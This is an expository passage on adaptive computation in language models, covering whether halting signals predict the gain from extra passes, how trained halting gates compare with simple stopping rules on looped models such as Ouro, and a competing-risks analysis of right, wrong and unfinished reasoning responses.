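A lower average delay doesn't show that a model waits only when waiting helps, because models with the same average delay can differ in accuracy. On the hard token from the earlier examples, accuracy was 0.50, 0.80 and 0.85 at the first three steps, and on the easy token it was 0.970, 0.971 and 0.972. A model that takes two steps on both tokens has an average accuracy of 0.89. With the same average delay, a model that takes three steps on the hard token and one on the easy token has an average accuracy of 0.91, and one that does the reverse has 0.74.

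A better test is whether a model's requests for delay predict how much the delay helps. Researchers can also check whether adaptive stopping beats a fixed number of steps when both use the same average amount of computation, and whether it beats a simple rule, such as stopping once the model is confident enough. In the published results, requests for delay only weakly predict how much the delay helps. Adaptive stopping can clearly beat a fixed number of steps, but trained halting gates often do no better than simple rules.

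### Do requests for delay predict the gain?

Galashov and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the don't-know probability $d_i$ with the gain from one more step, $t_{i+1}-t_i$. This method ranks the tokens by each quantity and measures how well the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they show no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

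| Discount factor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.383 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| 0.99 | 0.381 | 0.208 | 0.309 |

The correlations are all positive, so the model tends to ask for more time where the next step helps. But the relationship is weak. Even at the first step, one ranking accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other (0.383 squared), and at the second step, without a discount, it accounts for about 2%. Galashov and colleagues note that the correlations are statistically reliable partly because the sample was large.

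No model could reach a correlation of 1, because a model sets its don't-know probability without access to the correct token. After "lost his", for example, another step might raise the probability of "mind" and lower that of "keys", so whether waiting helps depends on which token is correct. The measure also covers only the next step, while training takes all later steps into account.

The discount made the model answer noticeably earlier, but it hardly changed how well the model chose when to wait. The correlation stayed the same at the first step and rose by 0.05 and 0.04 at the next two steps. Some improvement makes sense because a discount, unlike free delays, pushes the model to answer at once on tokens where waiting doesn't improve accuracy. But a discount mainly changes how large a gain must be to justify waiting, and gives the model no new information about which tokens will gain.

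A rank correlation can't show whether the model waits too much overall. If the model's don't-know probability were 0.99 wherever waiting helped and 0.98 wherever it didn't, the correlation could be high even though the model almost always waited. The measure could therefore miss a benefit of discounting, that the model stops waiting for very small gains.

### Uncertainty that computation can't remove

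A model that simply waits whenever it is unsure might produce similar correlations, because it will tend to wait where there is more to gain. If the correct token already has a probability of 0.98, another step can add at most 0.02. Galashov and colleagues don't compare their correlations with those of such a model.

Low confidence is also a poor guide to whether waiting will help, as the lottery example showed. Uncertainty about a lottery number is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the thing the model has to predict. Uncertainty about an unfinished multiplication is epistemic, meaning it comes from the model's own limits. Galashov and colleagues claim only that their loss can in principle distinguish the two. A model that waits whenever its confidence is low can't distinguish them, so it keeps waiting on the lottery number until it runs out of steps.

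Waiting helps only when the model already has the information it needs and hasn't finished using it, so even epistemic uncertainty is not always a reason to wait. A model that never learned the name of a village's mayor is uncertain because of its own limits, but more computation won't supply the name.

### Beating a fixed number of passes

Stopping rules are easier to compare in looped models, because researchers can record the answer after every pass and then apply different rules to the same records. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The models could run for up to six passes and had to infer how hard each expression was.

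Some of the models were trained without a halting gate, using a loss that gave each pass a fixed weight, either the same for every pass or larger for the early ones. Popescu and colleagues stopped these models either after a fixed number of passes or once the gap between the scores of the top two answers was large enough. Other models were trained together with a halting gate, much as Ouro was in its first stage. The table shows the average number of passes needed to reach each level of accuracy, over three training runs.

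| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Fixed number | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Equal weights | Score gap | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Linear gate, uniform target | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Larger early weights | Fixed number | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Larger early weights | Score gap | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, geometric target | Gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |

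With larger early weights, adaptive stopping based on the score gap reached 98% accuracy in 1.50 passes, while stopping after a fixed number of passes required 3.50. The task suits adaptive stopping well because the expressions vary so much in length.

The trained gates did much worse, even though Popescu and colleagues used the best setting they found for each type of gate. Larger gates needed 4.30 and 3.58 passes to reach 95%, and neither kind reached 98%. But the gates and the score gap ran on different networks, so the stopping rules may not explain the whole difference.

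Popescu and colleagues froze finished networks and trained new gates on top of them. The new gates stopped early with little loss of accuracy on a network trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on a network that had trained together with one. The main problem therefore seems to be what joint training does to the network. A stopping rule can't make up for answers that are wrong after every pass, and in one example a network trained with a gate was right only 76.1% of the time after all six passes, compared with 100% for one trained with fixed weights.

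The jointly trained gates did tend to stop later on harder expressions. A model can therefore wait longer on hard inputs, as the *Catch Your Breath* model seemed to, and still use its computation badly.

Popescu and colleagues also trained some of the new gates on the measured gain from each pass, as Zhu and colleagues did in Ouro's second stage. These gates tended to stop later than gates trained with the ordinary loss, and they gave no better balance of accuracy and computation. In Ouro's own results, by contrast, the second stage improved the gate.

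### Ouro's gate and simple rules

Popescu and colleagues also tested Ouro's released gate. For both model sizes and six standard tests, they compared it with the best of several simple rules, using separate questions to choose the rules and their thresholds. They conclude that simple rules often match or outperform trained gates, but the results on Ouro are more evenly split. The simple rule was more accurate with fewer passes in three of the twelve comparisons, and the gate was at least as accurate with fewer passes in three others. In the remaining six, one was more accurate and the other used fewer passes. The best simple rule also varied from test to test, so no single rule matched the gate everywhere.

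Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, ran a stricter comparison on the smaller Ouro model, using multiple-choice questions and one stopping decision per question. His main comparison was between Ouro's gate and a trained probe, a small statistical model that estimates whether the answer will stay the same in all later passes. He fixed this comparison in advance and ran it once on new questions. Secondary comparisons included several untrained rules.

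He used earlier questions to choose each method's threshold. He picked the one that saved the most computation while keeping the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the accuracy loss, compared with four passes, within one percentage point. The table shows selected results on 4,750 new questions from three tests, with each test counting equally.

| Stopping rule | Passes saved | Average passes |
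|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 23.9% | 3.04 |
| Small change in answer probabilities | 23.8% | 3.05 |
| Ouro's gate | 18.6% | 3.26 |
| Low entropy | 17.9% | 3.28 |
| High confidence | 17.1% | 3.32 |
| Fixed number for each test | 8.3% | 3.67 |

Every adaptive rule saved more passes than always stopping after a fixed number, but the fixed baseline was weak because it had to use the same whole number of passes for every question. It needed all four passes on two of the tests. Choosing between three and four at random would have been a fairer comparison. On the third test, HellaSwag, always stopping after three passes saved 25.0%, and the gate saved 26.2%. The gate stopped after three passes on 714 of the 750 questions, so varying the number by question added very little.

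The untrained rule that stops when another pass barely changes the answer probabilities did about as well as the trained probe. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. This rule can stop when the model's confidence is still low but more passes barely change the probabilities, which may be why it beat the confidence rule. However, in an earlier analysis on the development questions it saved only 20.7%, barely more than the gate's 20.4%, so its advantage may not hold elsewhere.

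### How the threshold can decide the winner

Pagadala then repeated the comparison without the confidence bound, accepting any threshold whose measured loss on the earlier questions was at most one point. This reversed the order: the gate saved 35.9% of passes and the probe 33.7%. Almost all of the gate's advantage came from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where its threshold lowered accuracy by 1.57 points on the new questions. Five of the six thresholds chosen this way lowered accuracy on the new questions by more than the one-point limit.

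Under the stricter rule, all the losses stayed within the limit, but the probe still lost an average of 0.39 points of accuracy, compared with 0.08 for the gate. Part of the probe's extra saving therefore came from giving up accuracy. To find out which method chooses better, a researcher would need to compare them at equal accuracy or equal computation, which neither of Pagadala's selection rules does.

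A threshold can also fail on a new kind of question. Pagadala used a single threshold per method on Social IQa, a test about social situations that he had kept out of the earlier stages. The probe stopped after two passes on 1,785 of the 1,930 questions. This saved 48% of the passes, which would look excellent if we saw only the average delay, but accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%. The gate kept its accuracy but saved only 3% of the passes.

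The two studies' results for simple rules differ partly because their tasks do. In the small models' task, every arithmetic expression has one answer, which a well-trained network can find within six passes. Low confidence on this task usually means unfinished work, so a confidence rule does very well. Ouro's test questions also depend on facts and judgements that more passes may not supply, and on those questions the confidence rule saved slightly less than the gate.

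How the rules are chosen also matters. Popescu and colleagues picked the best rule for each test, while Pagadala applied the same rules to all three. Popescu and colleagues often got the best results on Ouro with a rule that stops when the model's vectors hardly change direction between passes. That rule saved 17.4% in Pagadala's comparison, less than the gate did.

### Skipped passes and saved time

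Skipping a pass doesn't always save time. Pagadala notes that Ouro's released code runs all four passes before selecting one, so the savings he reports are estimates. On the small arithmetic models, stopping after an average of 1.26 passes instead of six made processing only 1.36 times as fast.

Much of the difficulty comes from processing many texts at once, because tokens that stop after different numbers of passes can't stay in the same batch. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built a system that regroups tokens between passes and replaces those that have stopped. With the thresholds they selected, Ouro produced text 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with four passes for every token, 96% to 99% of the speed-up they estimated was possible.

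Schwethelm and colleagues conclude that adaptive stopping can save real time, but they compare it only with running every pass. Always stopping after three passes could already make Ouro up to 1.33 times as fast, without any decisions about individual tokens. Their result shows that a good system can turn early stops into speed. It is compatible with the doubts about gates, because a speed-up alone doesn't show that the model stopped on the right tokens.

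### Right, wrong and unfinished answers

The same tests apply to reasoning models, with tokens in place of passes, but some responses reach the token cap without an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* handles these responses with competing risks, a method from medical statistics for cases where several events can end observation. Here the events are finishing with a correct answer or with a wrong one.

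At any budget of $B$ tokens, a response is in one of three states, and their probabilities add up to 1:

$$F_{\text{correct}}(B) + F_{\text{wrong}}(B) + S(B) = 1,$$

where $S(B)$ is the probability that it is still unfinished. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to find the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens, and a third was still testing small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096.

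Accuracy among finished responses can be misleading because the set of finished responses changes with the budget. These figures are invented:

| Budget | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% |
| 2,000 tokens | 70% | 16% | 14% | 81% |
| 4,000 tokens | 76% | 20% | 4% | 79% |

A larger budget produces more correct answers, so the fall in the last column doesn't show that longer reasoning hurts. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens gives 20 more correct answers out of 100 responses and uses at most 40,000 extra tokens. Raising it to 4,000 gives another six and uses at most 28,000 more tokens, so each additional correct answer may take more than twice as many tokens as before.

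The framework also describes the hazard, the rate at which unfinished responses reach correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts $c$ from the reward. Once the hazard is falling, continuing is worthwhile only while the hazard per token exceeds $c$. Before then, this rule can end a response too early, because the chance of finishing correctly may still be rising.

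The data cover 2,787 competition problems, with ten responses from each of ten model configurations. In every configuration, the estimated hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell. Correct answers continue to arrive after the peak, so the peak is not the best place to stop. The fall also doesn't prove that extra tokens become less useful on any one problem, because easier problems tend to finish first and the responses still running come increasingly from hard ones. The analysis adjusts for the content of each question, but this can't account for all the differences in difficulty.

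The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 usually wrote shorter responses, and most of their failures were wrong answers. Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4-26B were more accurate and wrote longer responses, and their failures were more often unfinished responses. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two kinds of failure. Raising the cap could help a model that runs out of tokens, but it would do little for one that finishes early with the wrong answer. Gemma4-31B had the highest share of correct answers and wrote short responses, so high accuracy on these problems did not require long reasoning.

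In one application, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* uses the estimated probabilities to choose a model and a token budget for each question before reasoning begins. With hypothetical token prices, this reduced the average cost by 53% compared with a strong reference, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. The saving comes from choosing both the model and the budget, so it doesn't measure how well any one model decides when to stop.

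The framework records how responses ended, but not what a model would have answered if it had stopped sooner. A model that gives a wrong answer after 3,000 tokens may have had the right one after 1,000. To find out, one must ask the model for an answer partway through and compare it with the final one, as Zhou and colleagues did.
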